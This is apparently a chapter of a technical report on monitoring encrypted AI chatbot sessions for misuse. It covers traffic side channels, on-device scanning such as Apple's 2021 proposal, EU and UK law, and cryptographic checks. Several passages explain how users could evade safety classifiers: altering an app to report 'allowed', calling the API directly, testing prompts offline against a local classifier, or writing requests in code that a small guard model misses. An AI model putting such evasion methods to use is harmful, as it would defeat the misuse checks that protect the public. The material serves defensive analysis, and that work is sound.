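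### What packet sizes and timing reveal

TLS leaves the size and timing of encrypted data visible, and these can reveal something about what a session contains. The ciphertext is as long as the plaintext plus a constant, and a hosted model often sends its reply one token at a time. If the constant is 60 bytes, encrypted pieces of 63, 65 and 68 bytes contain 3, 5 and 8 bytes of text. The time between pieces shows how quickly the model produced each one.

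*Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a paper on finding AI agents that employees run without approval, reports that Weiss and colleagues used token lengths to reconstruct 27% of the responses they intercepted and infer the topic of 53%.

In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether an observer could recognise a chosen topic without reconstructing any text. The two Microsoft researchers chose the legality of money laundering as the topic and had a language model write 100 versions of a question about it. They sent each version to 28 models 100 times, mixed with 11,716 unrelated questions from the website Quora, and inserted random extra spaces so that providers could not answer from a stored copy. They recorded the size and timing of the encrypted replies and trained three kinds of classifier to pick out the money-laundering conversations. They kept 20 of the 100 versions out of training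 to test the classifiers.

The researchers measured the classifier's success by its precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are about the topic, and recall is the share of conversations about the topic that the classifier flags. Raising one usually lowers the other, so the researchers combined them into one score, the area under the precision-recall curve. A perfect classifier scores 100% and random guessing scores about 50%.

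The best classifier scored 98% or more on 13 of the 28 models in the paper's table, although its text gives the number as 17. Packet sizes carried most of the information. For Mistral Large, sizes alone gave a score that rounds to 100%, while timing alone gave 64%. Scores were between 82% and 84% for three Gemini models, and 71% and 78% for two of Amazon's Nova models. Scores also depended on how a company serves the model. For GPT-4o mini, the score was 98.6% on OpenAI's servers and 93.4% on Microsoft's.

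McDonald and Bar Or then estimated how the classifiers would perform if only one conversation in about 10,000 concerned the topic. For 17 models they projected 100% precision at 20% recall, so an observer would find a fifth of the target conversations with no false alarms. The evidence for this is thin. Other values in their table imply that they tested each classifier on only about 2,340 unrelated conversations. None of these set off an alarm, but a single false alarm would have cut the projected precision below 5%. They acknowledge that they are extrapolating and advise a conservative reading.

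The target was also unusually uniform. Nearly all of the 100 questions were about the law on money laundering, many of them only about whether it is illegal, and the answers were probably similar. The unrelated questions were about subjects such as rainbows, coding courses and love. However, the classifiers improved with more data, and McDonald and Bar Or expect long conversations to reveal more than the single exchanges they tested.

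They tried three defences, and found that each lowered the score without removing the leak.

| Defence | Model tested | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add text of random length to each piece | GPT-4o mini (Microsoft) | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| Send five tokens at a time | GPT-4o mini (OpenAI) | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Insert fake packets | GPT-4o mini (OpenAI) | 98.1% | 93.3% |

GPT-4o mini was unusually hard to protect, but sending five tokens at a time removed most of the risk for most of the other models tested. Adding fake packets doubled or tripled the traffic.

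McDonald and Bar Or began notifying providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI introduced defences that August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October, while some other providers declined or did not reply. OpenAI and Microsoft chose random padding, which Cloudflare had already adopted after the attack by Weiss and colleagues. McDonald and Bar Or thought padding probably made the attack impractical with current techniques. They collected their main results before these fixes, so the scores do not apply to the services that have since added defences.

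### Traffic analysis as a safety monitor

The same technique could in principle flag misuse without anyone decrypting a session. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing this, because one of its six prompt categories is adversarial requests. The others are summarisation, code, mathematics, logic and technical explanation. The researchers ran ten open models on their own server and sent each of 60 prompts to each model 100 times. A classifier that used only the encrypted replies, and had not been trained on the test prompts, chose the right category 67% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing. The paper's abstract gives 77%, but the detailed results do not support that figure.

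For adversarial requests, precision was 66% and recall 71%. Since each category made up a sixth of the data, these figures imply that the classifier wrongly flagged about 7% of harmless conversations. Misuse is much rarer in real traffic. If 100 of a provider's million daily conversations were misuse, the classifier would flag 71 of them and about 72,000 harmless ones, so only about one alert in a thousand would be correct. A second classifier could read the flagged conversations and separate misuse from false alarms, but it would need plaintext, and a provider with access to plaintext could run that classifier on everything.

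A classifier's errors are unlikely to be independent across one person's sessions, so combining the sessions probably helps less than it would with independent errors. A hospital engineer who asks about security flaws every day would probably get similar answers every day, and the classifier would make the same mistake repeatedly. If the errors were independent, three alerts in three sessions would raise the probability of misuse from one in 10,000 to about one in 11, assuming that anyone misusing the model did so in every session.

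Even a much more accurate classifier would detect only the traffic pattern of a reply. A safety check needs to distinguish a question about money laundering law from a request for help laundering money, and McDonald and Bar Or did not test whether traffic patterns can do this. A refusal may also produce different traffic from a harmful answer, so the monitor could end up flagging requests the model had already refused.

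A user who knows about the monitor can change the traffic, for example by asking for the answer in another format or by requesting the whole reply at once through the API. Pouryousef and colleagues found that wrapping prompts in extra instructions cut their accuracy at identifying the model from 93% to 70%. They did not run the same test on adversarial requests. The provider would also have to retrain the monitor whenever it changed a model or its method of sending tokens. Because the monitor works on a reply already in transit, it would usually raise an alert too late to block the answer.

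AI agents, which call a model many times to carry out a task, leave a more distinctive pattern. Pouryousef and colleagues identified which of ten kinds of task a team of agents was doing with about 85% accuracy, and with 67% to 78% accuracy from one agent's traffic. But every task belonged to one of the ten kinds, all the agents used the same small model, and accuracy fell from 83% to 52% when the agents coordinated in a way that was absent from the classifier's training data. Knowing the kind of task, such as coding or research, also reveals little about intent. According to *Detecting Shadow AI*, the method needs a recording point on the network and separate training for each agent and provider, and it cannot connect the traffic to a particular user or program.

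Even an inaccurate monitor can harm privacy. A government could use the classifier against dissidents, as it could a wiretap, and might accept an error rate that would make the tool useless to a provider. McDonald and Bar Or name internet carriers and governments among the likely attackers. If providers left the leak unfixed for their own monitoring, everyone else on the network path could use it too.

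A provider could limit this by padding the outer connection to the user and measuring the unpadded pieces on its own servers as they leave a TEE. Observers on the network would then learn less, but the provider would be inferring the subject of conversations it had promised not to read.

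## Checks on the user's device

A safety classifier on the user's device can read the session even when encryption protects it along the rest of its route. But the person the classifier is checking usually controls the device.

### How a check on the device works

*Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson et al., 2021), a report by fourteen security researchers, describes the steps that most forms of client-side scanning share.

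1. An organisation decides what to look for. It supplies either fingerprints of known material or examples for training a classifier.
2. The maker of an app or operating system builds the fingerprints or the classifier into its software and sends it out with a normal update.
3. The scanner runs on the device when the user does something relevant, such as attaching a photo.
4. If it finds a match, the device warns the user, blocks the action or reports it to someone else, who may be a parent, a company or the police. Reports will probably go through another automated check on a server, and perhaps to a human reviewer.
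5. The organisation revises its material as new content appears, and the next update carries the changes.

The fingerprint of an image is called a perceptual hash. A simple version shrinks the picture to a grid of eight by eight grey squares and writes 1 for each square brighter than the average and 0 for the rest. The resulting 64 digits barely change if someone resizes the picture or converts it to black and white. Real systems use more elaborate functions. Some, like Apple's, count two images as a match only if their hashes are equal, while Microsoft's PhotoDNA also accepts hashes that are close.

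A hash can find only copies of pictures that somebody has already listed, so hashes can help a hosted model only with the images and files that users upload. A trained classifier can recognise new material of a similar type, and is usually the best way to filter text. The hospital engineer's question about remote-access software is new text, so it needs a classifier. Word lists filter text badly. Abelson and colleagues mention a Europol list of about 5,000 words for drugs and guns, which would flag many hunters, gun collectors and writers if every phone ran it.

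### Apple's 2021 proposal

Apple announced in August 2021 that it would look for known child sexual abuse material in photos stored in iCloud. Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children* (2021) outlines the scheme, and a threat-model review by Apple (2021) gives the details.

Apple could not make the hashes itself because the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) is the only non-governmental organisation in the United States that may legally hold images of child sexual abuse. Apple planned to use only hashes supplied by at least two child-safety organisations under different governments. It would then encrypt the list and ship the same version to every user worldwide as part of the operating system.

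Just before a photo went to iCloud, the phone would compute its hash with a function called NeuralHash. It would compare the hash with the encrypted list by private set intersection, a cryptographic protocol that finds the items two parties have in common without exposing the rest. In Apple's version, only the server could learn whether a photo had matched, so users could not test pictures to find out what was on the list. The phone would put the encrypted result, the hash and a low-resolution copy of the photo into a "safety voucher" and upload it with the photo.

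Apple would still learn nothing from a single match, because each voucher had two layers of encryption. Apple could open the outer layer only for a match. The inner layer needed a key that the phone had split into shares using threshold secret sharing. In the standard method, the key is the height of a curve at zero, and each share is another point on the curve. Two points determine a straight line, three determine a parabola, and 30 determine a polynomial of degree 29. With a polynomial of that degree, 30 shares reveal the key, while 29 leave every possible value equally likely. The phone would also replace some vouchers with dummies, so that Apple could not count an account's matches while the number was below the threshold.

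Above the threshold, the server could open only the matching vouchers. It would check the low-resolution copies with another hash function, which Apple kept secret. An employee would then look at them and, if they showed abuse, close the account and report it to NCMEC. In *Technical Assessment of CSAM Detection*, a review that Apple published, the cryptographer Pinkas judged the underlying techniques well established and well tested.

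Apple tested NeuralHash on 100 million ordinary photographs and found three false matches. It found none among about 500,000 pornographic pictures of adults. To be cautious, it assumed an error rate of one in a million, about 33 times the rate it had measured. It wanted to flag fewer than one account in a trillion by mistake, so it set the threshold at 30 matching images. If errors are independent, this threshold meets that goal even for a library of more than five million photos. But a burst of nearly identical photos will tend to produce the same error repeatedly, and an attacker can create false matches on purpose.

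After public protests, Apple paused the plan within about a month. It dropped the plan in late 2022, saying, as Cult of Mac reported, "Children can be protected without companies combing through personal data." Apple explained the decision more fully in an August 2023 letter to the Heat Initiative, a child-protection group that wanted it to reconsider. *Apple begründet Aus für automatischen Foto-Scan*, a German news report by Pitz, reprints the letter. In it, Erik Neuenschwander, Apple's director of user privacy and child safety, wrote that scanning everyone's stored photos would give data thieves new openings. He expected that scanning for one type of content would create demand to scan for others, and asked how users could be sure that nobody had used the tool to look for political or religious activity. He added that scanning on other platforms had caught innocent people who had shared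 normal pictures of their babies.

In 2021, Apple argued that its design kept the scanner to its stated purpose. In its 2023 letter, Apple agreed with its critics that no design could guarantee this, though it did not dispute the cryptography.

### Protecting the user and policing the user

Apple did release Communication Safety, another scanner that it had announced at the same time. Available since December 2021, it uses a classifier on a child's device to look for nudity in pictures that the child receives or tries to send. If it finds any, it blurs the picture, warns the child and offers help. By 2023 Apple had switched it on by default for all child accounts, extended it to video and added a similar warning for adults. Apple doesn't receive the pictures or learn anything about them.

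People who want a warning have no reason to disable the program that gives it. If the program flags a picture by mistake, they can view it anyway. Google's scam detection for Android, which reached its Messages and Phone apps in 2025, also warns the user when a model on the phone finds patterns typical of fraud. Abelson and colleagues put antivirus software and ad blockers in this category too, and contrast them with client-side scanning, which "acts against the user".

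Parental controls are harder to classify. A child may want to turn them off, but a parent controls the account. Similarly, the hospital can prevent the engineer from removing a scanner from a work laptop, but not from the engineer's own phone. Such control can also be abused. Abelson and colleagues warn that alerts about nude pictures could tell parents that a child is gay, or help a violent partner monitor a victim. Apple's 2021 design for Communication Safety included an optional alert to the parents of children under 13. The child would first see two warnings and could cancel without anyone being told, and nobody could enable the feature on an adult's account.

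### Modified apps and attestation

A chatbot app could run a classifier on each prompt, attach the verdict "allowed" or "blocked", and encrypt both. The provider's server would read only the verdict and refuse blocked prompts. Someone who wants help with malware could alter the app to always attach "allowed", or write a program that sends messages in the same format without running a classifier. In either case, the server would receive the same verdict that an unaltered app sends with an allowed prompt.

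Apple's photo scanner was better protected, because the phone could not read the results in its vouchers and so could not remove only the incriminating ones. But a modified phone could compute a voucher from a harmless picture and upload it with an illegal one. Users could avoid the scan more simply by turning off iCloud Photos.

Phone makers offer some protection through app attestation services such as Apple's App Attest and Google's Play Integrity. In Apple's version, the app creates a key in a protected part of the phone, and Apple certifies that the key belongs to a genuine copy of the app on a genuine device. The app then signs its requests with the key, and the provider can reject requests without a valid signature. This stops someone who has merely edited the app or written a replacement.

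The phone maker's confirmation that an app is unmodified gives less protection against someone who has taken over the phone's operating system, because they can change what the app does while it runs without altering the app itself. Many phones are vulnerable to such takeovers. Abelson and colleagues observe that many manufacturers stop providing security updates for Android phones once they are no longer on sale, which leaves the phones open to publicly known attacks. A provider could refuse all phones that lack recent updates, but this would exclude many innocent people who cannot afford a new one. A cryptographic proof that the device ran the check honestly would rely less on the phone maker, but requires a lot of computation for a large classifier.

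Even a genuine app gives an attacker a copy of the classifier to practise on. The attacker can rephrase a prompt offline until the classifier passes it, and the provider sees only the successful version. Abelson and colleagues report that the only real defence known in 2021 against model extraction was to keep the model on a server, monitor queries and cut off anyone who seemed to be trying to copy it. The provider cannot do this when the classifier runs offline on the user's device.

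### The case against client-side scanning, and the replies

Abelson and colleagues conclude that no version of client-side scanning would help the police substantially without undue risk to law-abiding people. Evasion is one of the reasons they give.

Abelson and colleagues argue that the scope of scanning would expand. A scanner on a server can read only what people send to or through that server, while a scanner on a phone may be able to reach notes and photos that never leave the phone. Only a policy decision keeps it from scanning them, and a software update can reverse that decision. They argue that governments will press for such updates and that companies will give in. As evidence, they cite an EU resolution on encryption that already covered terrorism and organised crime as well as child abuse. They also note that Apple moved its Chinese users' iCloud data to data centres under a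 state-owned company's control, and removed an opposition voting app from its Russian store.

Apple had tried to design its scanner to prevent misuse. NeuralHash could recognise only copies of listed pictures, and the scanner ran only on photos bound for iCloud. Because every user received the same operating system, Apple could not send a different list to one country's dissidents, and outside researchers could inspect the code. These safeguards limited the version Apple described, but they did not prevent Apple from releasing a different one.

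The evidence is mixed on whether governments would demand that narrow scanning systems be expanded. China required software called Green Dam on new PCs from 2009. It was advertised as a pornography filter but also reported phrases such as "Falun Gong", the name of a banned religious movement. The government misrepresented this censorship tool from the start, so it isn't an example of a narrow system that gradually expanded. In the EU, negotiators have since moved to exclude encrypted messages from scanning. But many member states want scanning of unencrypted messages to detect new child abuse images as well as known ones, and to detect grooming, in which an adult approaches a child online for sexual abuse.

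Another objection is that users cannot inspect the list of targets. Publishing the images would be a crime, and even their hashes can reveal what they show. Abelson and colleagues cite a finding that a PhotoDNA hash can be turned back into a grey thumbnail of 26 by 26 pixels, sometimes clear enough to identify a person. Users therefore have to trust the organisations that compile the list, but an attacker could bribe, coerce or hack their staff. An attacker could also alter a real abuse image until its hash matches that of a protest photograph, and submit it. Anyone checking the list would see only abuse images, but the scanner would also search for the protest photograph.

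Apple's answer was to use only hashes supplied by two organisations under different governments, and to let an auditor confirm this. Abelson and colleagues reply that governments collude, and ask what Apple would do with a joint list from Russia and Belarus. An auditor could also confirm only that Apple had combined the lists correctly, not what the pictures were. Human review is a better safeguard, because if a government had added pictures of a protest, an employee who opened the vouchers would see that they didn't show a crime, but it fails if a government can tell the company what to report.

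Abelson and colleagues also argue that scanners create new ways to attack people. Attackers can study the scanner's code on their own phones. They can try to take over the system that distributes updates, as French and Dutch police did with EncroChat, a messaging app popular with drug dealers. They can also send a victim innocent-looking pictures that set off an alarm. Green Dam had a flaw that let any website its users visited take control of their computers.

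Measured results for perceptual hashing support much of this. In one study, almost invisible changes let 99.9% of the images escape detection. Outsiders took barely two weeks to reconstruct NeuralHash from a version already on iPhones. Within 48 hours of the code's publication, others had made multiple images that falsely matched a chosen target, along with a toolkit for making more.

Apple's threshold, secret hash and human reviewers would have caught many deliberate false matches before they reached the police. Abelson and colleagues also accept that a scanner with restricted access to the phone, like Apple's, is much less likely to be taken over as Green Dam was. Defenders of scanning don't have to claim that it stops experts. Facebook reported more than 20 million suspected cases of child abuse material in the United States in one year, mostly or entirely from scanning on servers, so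 many people evidently do nothing effective to hide it.

*Privacy-preserving Moderation of Illegal Online Content* (Stockwell, Wake and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Alan Turing Institute in London, argues that privacy and safety are compatible. It recommends that encrypted platforms try private set intersection and related techniques, starting with checks before upload. It also calls for tests of how much data these systems expose and how well they resist attack, as well as how accurate they are. Such techniques can keep unmatched content hidden, which addresses a serious privacy concern. They do not determine who chooses what the checks look for, a problem Apple's critics raised and Apple eventually acknowledged.

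### Device checks for hosted models

The objection about scope is weaker for a classifier inside a chatbot's own app, because the app already handles the prompt and the classifier needs no access to other files on the phone. A scanner built into the operating system that checked text in every app would be much more intrusive. The objection about secret targets is stronger for text, because a text classifier has no list of targets that two organisations could compare. Its targets are implicit in billions of numbers, and Abelson and colleagues warn that someone can hide an extra target in them during training.

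A classifier that runs on the user's device has to be small enough to fit in its memory. A model's parameters are the numbers it learns in training, and a model with one billion of them takes up about half a gigabyte if each occupies four bits. A phone with eight gigabytes of memory can run a model of that size alongside other apps. Meta showed in late 2024 that it could compress a safety classifier called Llama Guard to 440 megabytes and run it on an ordinary Android phone. The larger version of gpt-oss-safeguard, a classifier that OpenAI released in October 2025, has about 117 billion parameters. At four bits each, they would fill nearly 60 gigabytes, which is practical on a data-centre chip but not on a phone.

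A small classifier may do well on a narrow job such as spotting nudity or common scams. It is at a greater disadvantage when it guards a much larger model, because a user can write a request in a simple code, an uncommon language or a long technical document that the large model understands and the small one doesn't. The provider can keep improving its hosted model, but the classifier still has to fit on the phones people already own.

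A classifier on the device is also slower to update than one on the provider's server, because an app update has to reach millions of devices and some users will delay it. Apple deliberately ruled out separate updates to its hash list. This made the scanner slower to change but easier to trust, because researchers could confirm that everyone had the same list.

A further problem with checking the model's reply on the device is that the decrypted answer is already on the user's machine when the check runs. The app can decline to display it, but a modified app can display it anyway.

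The most direct way to avoid a device check is to call the API instead of using the app. Developers call the API from programs they write themselves, and the provider cannot rely on those programs to run its classifier. Attestation cannot fix this, because the provider has no app on the customer's server to attest. If the provider checks API requests on its own server and relies on the device only for encrypted chats in the app, attackers have a reason to modify the app instead.

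Checks on the device are useful even when the model is hosted. Before sending a prompt, an app can warn the user that it contains a patient's name, which no check at the provider can do. The app can show a distressed user where to find help without telling anyone else. It can also discourage casual misuse, but the most dangerous requests need a check that the user cannot remove.

### The law on scanning encrypted messages

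EU law has moved away from scanning encrypted messages, on the device or elsewhere. In May 2022, the European Commission proposed a permanent regulation that critics call "Chat Control". According to Mondaq's *Chat Control*, the proposal would have let authorities order even end-to-end encrypted services to scan for abuse images and grooming. The European Parliament excluded encrypted services from its version in November 2023. In October 2025 Denmark, which then chaired the Council of member states, proposed dropping mandatory orders.

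A temporary exemption from EU privacy rules allowed companies to scan messages voluntarily from 2021 until it expired on 3 April 2026. The EU restored it in July in a narrower form, Regulation (EU) 2026/1881, which runs until 3 April 2028 and does not apply to end-to-end encrypted communications. Bluewin's *EU Reaches Consensus on "Chat Monitoring"* reports that the earlier exemption permitted client-side scanning and that the new one rules it out.

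Negotiations on the permanent regulation were still under way at the start of December 2026. In June, *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase* (Meister, 2026) described a dispute over whether companies should be allowed to scan all users or be required to scan suspects. *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins* (Rudl, 2026) reported that a round of talks at the end of September failed to settle the scanning of private chats. The negotiators have provisionally agreed to exclude end-to-end encrypted content, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), a summary by the anoni.net community, but the final text could still change. At least nine governments want to let companies look for known images, new images and grooming. Parliament wants searches to be approved in advance and limited to known images and specific users. The next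 round of talks was due on 8 December.

British law leaves more room for scanning. Section 121 of the Online Safety Act 2023 allows the communications regulator, Ofcom, to order a service to use accredited technology to find child sexual abuse material in private as well as public messages, or to make its best efforts to develop such technology. The Act has no exemption for end-to-end encryption, so a messaging company that cannot read messages on its servers might have to scan them on users' devices to comply. Accredited technology must meet minimum standards of accuracy, and in September 2023 the government told Parliament that Ofcom would issue an order only where technically feasible. These orders are separate from the Act's general safety duties, under which Ofcom's *Platforms must take stronger action to combat child sexual abuse material online* (2026) announced stricter measures for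 sites and apps in November 2026.

These laws deal mainly with content that people send or show to each other. The EU exemption covers services that carry messages between people, so it probably does not apply to a conversation between one person and a model. An EU ban on scanning encrypted messages would therefore probably not stop a chatbot provider from putting a classifier in its own app, although general data-protection law would still apply. The section 121 power covers search engines and services on which users encounter each other's content.

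## Checks on encrypted content without decrypting it

Running a check on the provider's server exposes the content, while running it on the user's device gives the user control over the check. Cryptographers have looked for ways to avoid this choice. A network device can search encrypted traffic for known strings, a user can prove that a hidden message obeys a rule, or a server can run a classifier on ciphertext.

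### Searching encrypted traffic for known strings

Sherry, Lan and colleagues (2015), in *BlindBox*, designed a middlebox that looks for suspicious strings in a session without having the key to it.

1. When a connection opens, the middlebox obtains an encrypted form of every keyword on its list. It uses a garbled circuit, a technique that lets parties compute a result together without seeing each other's inputs. The middlebox doesn't learn the key that the two ends share, and the ends don't learn the keywords.
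2. The sender encrypts the message with TLS as usual. It also cuts the plaintext into overlapping strings of eight bytes, one starting at each character, and encrypts each string separately.
3. The middlebox compares these encrypted strings with its encrypted keywords.
4. If two match, the middlebox learns which keyword occurred and where, and can block the connection. In a more intrusive version, a match also gives it the session key, so it can decrypt everything.

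If the same string always produced the same ciphertext, the middlebox could count repeated phrases and guess what they were. BlindBox therefore mixes a changing number into each encryption. The middlebox can use that number to compute the ciphertexts of its own keywords, but it learns nothing about other strings.

A dishonest sender could attach harmless strings to a harmful message. To catch this, the receiver decrypts the message, recomputes the encrypted strings and compares them with the ones the sender attached. BlindBox therefore needs either the sender or the receiver to be honest. For a hosted model, the honest receiver would be the provider's server, which can already read the prompt, or a program in a TEE.

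BlindBox searches quickly but is slow to set up. With about 3,000 rules, a typical number for a system that detects network intrusions, setup took 97 seconds for each new connection, so the researchers recommended BlindBox for connections that stay open a long time. Each encrypted string takes five bytes, which adds about five kilobytes to a prompt of 1,000 characters.

BlindBox can find a password, a document's watermark or a line from known malware. It matches characters rather than meaning, so a user can evade it by rewording the prompt or writing it in a simple code, and it raises the same false alarms as a word list.

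### Proving that a hidden message follows a rule

*Zero-Knowledge Middleboxes* (Grubbs, Arun and colleagues, 2022) proposes a design in which the user's computer does most of the computation. The computer sends ordinary TLS traffic and attaches a zero-knowledge proof, which shows the middlebox that the plaintext complies with the network's rule and reveals nothing else about it. The website needs no new software.

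The proof must show that the user's key is the one agreed when the connection opened, that the ciphertext decrypts to a particular message under that key, and that the relevant part of the message satisfies the rule. The first condition is necessary because the encryption methods in TLS do not tie a ciphertext to a single key. Without it, a dishonest user could prepare a ciphertext that decrypts to a forbidden message under the real key and a permitted one under another key, then prove that the permitted message satisfies the rule.

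Their main example is a filter for domain names. Suppose a school blocks a million websites and a pupil's laptop looks up an address over an encrypted connection. If the school keeps its list in alphabetical order, the laptop can prove that the hidden address falls between two neighbouring entries and so is not on the list. If the list is stored in a hash tree, which lets a short chain of hashes show that an entry belongs to a long list, the proof needs only about 20 hashes for each neighbour.

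On a connection that stays open, the user's computer took several seconds to create each proof, and the middlebox took 2 to 5 milliseconds to check it. Some other applications took tens of seconds, and the user's computer might have to store hundreds of megabytes of data to make proofs. A later system, *Zombie* (Zhang, DeStefano and colleagues, 2024), does most of the computation while the connection is idle. It cut the delay for a domain lookup to less than 300 milliseconds and added rules based on regular expressions, which describe text with a fixed format, such as a payment-card number.

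An advantage of zero-knowledge middleboxes is that nobody has to decrypt a verdict. The middlebox blocks any message without a valid proof, and a user whose message breaks the rule cannot produce one. But the proof has to cover the right layer of encryption. If an app encrypts a prompt to a program in a TEE and then sends it through TLS, a proof about the contents of the TLS layer covers only the inner ciphertext. The app would also have to prove that the prompt inside that ciphertext follows the rule.

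### Running a classifier on ciphertext

Fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) allows a server to check the meaning of a prompt it cannot read, by running a neural network classifier on the encrypted text. The resulting score is also encrypted, and normally only the user can decrypt it.

A toy version shows how a server can add two numbers without seeing them. The user picks a secret key, 37. To encrypt the number 300, the user picks a random number, 52, and a small error, 2, and sends the pair (52, 52 × 37 + 300 + 2), which is (52, 2226). To encrypt 500, the user picks 81 and an error of −1, and sends (81, 3496). The server adds the pairs to get (133, 5722). The user subtracts 133 × 37 from 5722 to get 801, then rounds to the nearest hundred to get the sum, 800. Anyone could break this version, but real schemes replace the key and the random numbers with long lists of numbers, and nobody knows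 an efficient way to break them.

The server can also multiply an encrypted number by a known one, such as a weight in a classifier. This multiplies the error too, and multiplying two encrypted numbers increases it further. Once the error is too large, the result is unreadable, so the server has to refresh the ciphertext before then with an operation called bootstrapping, which takes a lot of computation.

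Neural networks alternate between steps that only add and multiply and nonlinear steps, such as setting negative numbers to zero. Hugging Face's *Towards Encrypted Large Language Models with FHE* describes a form of bootstrapping that looks up a nonlinear function in a table while refreshing the ciphertext, and notes that this takes far longer than the linear steps. Designers using CKKS, a scheme that computes on approximate numbers, commonly replace the function with a polynomial instead. A polynomial that fits well between −1 and 1 can be badly wrong at 50, and language models occasionally produce such extreme values internally. Hanrot, Kim and colleagues (2026) report that designers need high-degree polynomials to handle these values, which makes evaluation slow, and that existing systems also scale poorly with prompt length.

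Moving data around also takes a lot of computation. A ciphertext can hold thousands of numbers in fixed positions, and combining numbers in different positions requires an operation called a rotation. *ELLMo* (Guzelhan, Daksha and colleagues, 2026) identifies these rotations and the nonlinear steps as the main reasons FHE is poorly suited to the transformer, the design behind most language models.

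Secure multiparty computation divides the data among several computers instead. To share the number 40, a user might send 9,327 to one server and 713 to another. The arithmetic keeps only the last four digits, so the total of 10,040 counts as 40. Either share alone looks random. The servers can add shared numbers without contacting each other, but they have to exchange messages to multiply two of them. At the end, they send their shares of the classifier's score to whoever is supposed to read it. If the servers pool their shares of the prompt, they can read it.

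A neural network needs a very large number of these exchanges. *Private LLM Inference with Homomorphic Encryption* (Lim, Agrawal and El Abbadi, 2026) contrasts this communication overhead with FHE, where the user can send one message and wait. *PUMA* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2023) took about five minutes to produce one token from a seven-billion-parameter model shared among three parties.

For a hosted model, neither technique is useful on its own. If the model processes the prompt in plaintext on the provider's server, the provider can run an ordinary classifier there. Encrypted classification makes sense if the model also runs on ciphertext, or if the classifier belongs to an outside company that shouldn't see the prompt.

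### Who opens the verdict

With fully homomorphic encryption (FHE), the user normally holds the only key, so the server cannot read the verdict it produces. The server can ask the user to decrypt the verdict and report it, but the user can report "allowed" when the verdict was "blocked".

The user could attach a zero-knowledge proof that the reported verdict is the decryption of the server's ciphertext. Proving a single decryption is much easier than proving a whole run of the classifier. The server can withhold the model's encrypted answer until it receives a valid proof of "allowed", so the user can't get the answer by refusing to cooperate.

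Reporting a result can reveal the user's key. In the toy version above, if the user reported the unrounded 801, the server, which knows the pair (133, 5722), could calculate the key as (5722 − 801) ÷ 133 = 37. Li and Micciancio showed in 2021 that CKKS had this weakness. Users can protect themselves by adding random noise to a result before sharing it. Reporting only "allowed" or "blocked" reveals much less than a precise score, although a score very close to the threshold may still need noise.

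A server can also enforce the classifier's verdict without being told what it is. Suppose the classifier's encrypted output is 1 for a blocked prompt and 0 for an allowed one. The server subtracts this output from 1 and multiplies every number in the encrypted answer by the result. An allowed answer is unchanged, and a blocked one decrypts to zeros. The output has to be almost exactly 0 or 1, which requires an extra nonlinear step. Because this method raises no alert, the provider cannot tell that someone has tried 500 versions of the same request, and the user can keep rephrasing until an answer comes back.

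To raise alerts, the provider must be able to decrypt the classifier's verdicts, but the same key also decrypts the prompt. The parties can split the key between the provider and either the user or an independent organisation acting for the user, so that decryption requires both parts. The second holder must know what they are helping to decrypt, because a dishonest provider could present the encrypted prompt as a verdict, or run a different classifier that flags mentions of a trade union.

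The provider could prove that it obtained the encrypted result by running an agreed classifier on the encrypted prompt. The proof has to cover every step of the homomorphic computation, which already takes far more arithmetic than running the classifier on unencrypted text. The user could instead repeat the computation and compare the results, but would need a copy of the classifier and a lot of computing power. Even a perfect proof shows only that the provider ran the agreed classifier, so someone still has to examine that classifier for hidden targets, as with client-side scanning.

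### Proofs that a classifier ran correctly

Zero-knowledge proofs can also verify the result of a classifier that runs on plaintext. A user's computer could run the classifier on the prompt and send the provider the result, with a proof that it came from the right classifier and the right prompt. A modified app could not forge the proof, so this would prevent the cheating that makes ordinary device checks unreliable.

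Proofs for language models still take too long to generate. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) took up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters, and the proof was smaller than 200 kilobytes. *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reported a proof for GPT-2 in less than 25 seconds. GPT-2 dates from 2019, and its smallest version has about 124 million parameters, roughly a thousandth as many as the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model.

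Both systems address a different problem, in which a provider keeps its model secret and proves to a customer that it ran the promised one. The provider can create this proof on a powerful server, but in a misuse check, the user's phone or laptop would have to create it. As with other device checks, an attacker could test prompts offline, and any harmful prompt the classifier wrongly allowed would still have a valid proof.

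### What encrypted language models cost

Encrypted inference has become much faster, but it started out very slow. On ordinary processors, fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) can be up to 100,000 times slower than normal computation, according to a project description in the EU research database CORDIS. Zama, a company that develops FHE software, once estimated that a single encrypted token cost about $5,000. Its figures imply a billion bootstrapping operations per token. Zama thought the cost had to fall to one cent, a 500,000-fold improvement that it expected within about five years.

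Researchers have since moved this computation to graphics processors. *EncryptedLLM* (2025) used them to run GPT-2 on encrypted text more than 200 times faster than on a conventional processor. In September 2025, the chip company Cornami and its partner DESILO announced that they had deployed a language model based on fully homomorphic encryption (FHE), and claimed that it ran at real-world speed (Cornami, 2025).

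The clearest public figures come from Belfort Labs, a spin-off from the Belgian university KU Leuven, which released a research preview called Bel-0 on 30 November 2026. De Poorter (2026), the company's chief executive, writes in *Bel-0 never sees your prompt. It still knows the answer* that it runs Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with eight billion parameters, at two tokens per second. He says this is more than 20 times faster than the best academic prototypes. He also calls Bel-0 the first large language model to run entirely on encrypted data, which is hard to reconcile with Cornami's earlier announcement unless "entirely" rules out Cornami's system.

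*Bel-0 Runs an AI Chatbot on Data It Never Decrypts* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Bel-0 uses CKKS on eight Nvidia B200 processors. All 32 of the model's layers and the selection of each new token run on ciphertext, so the user doesn't have to decrypt anything partway through.

Clubic's *Ce chatbot chiffré peut répondre à vos questions* relays the findings of WIRED magazine's test of Bel-0. Bel-0 costs more than 600 times as much to run as a normal model of its kind and is about 70 times slower. It forgets earlier questions and often makes mistakes. Creating a user's own keys takes about an hour, so the demonstration uses one key for everyone. Belfort stores that key and can therefore read the conversations, although the company describes a system in which only the user can. The cryptographer Matthew Green considers Bel-0 a major technical achievement but far from practical use, according to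 Takvim's *Yapay zekaya yazdıklarınız artık size kalıyor!*.

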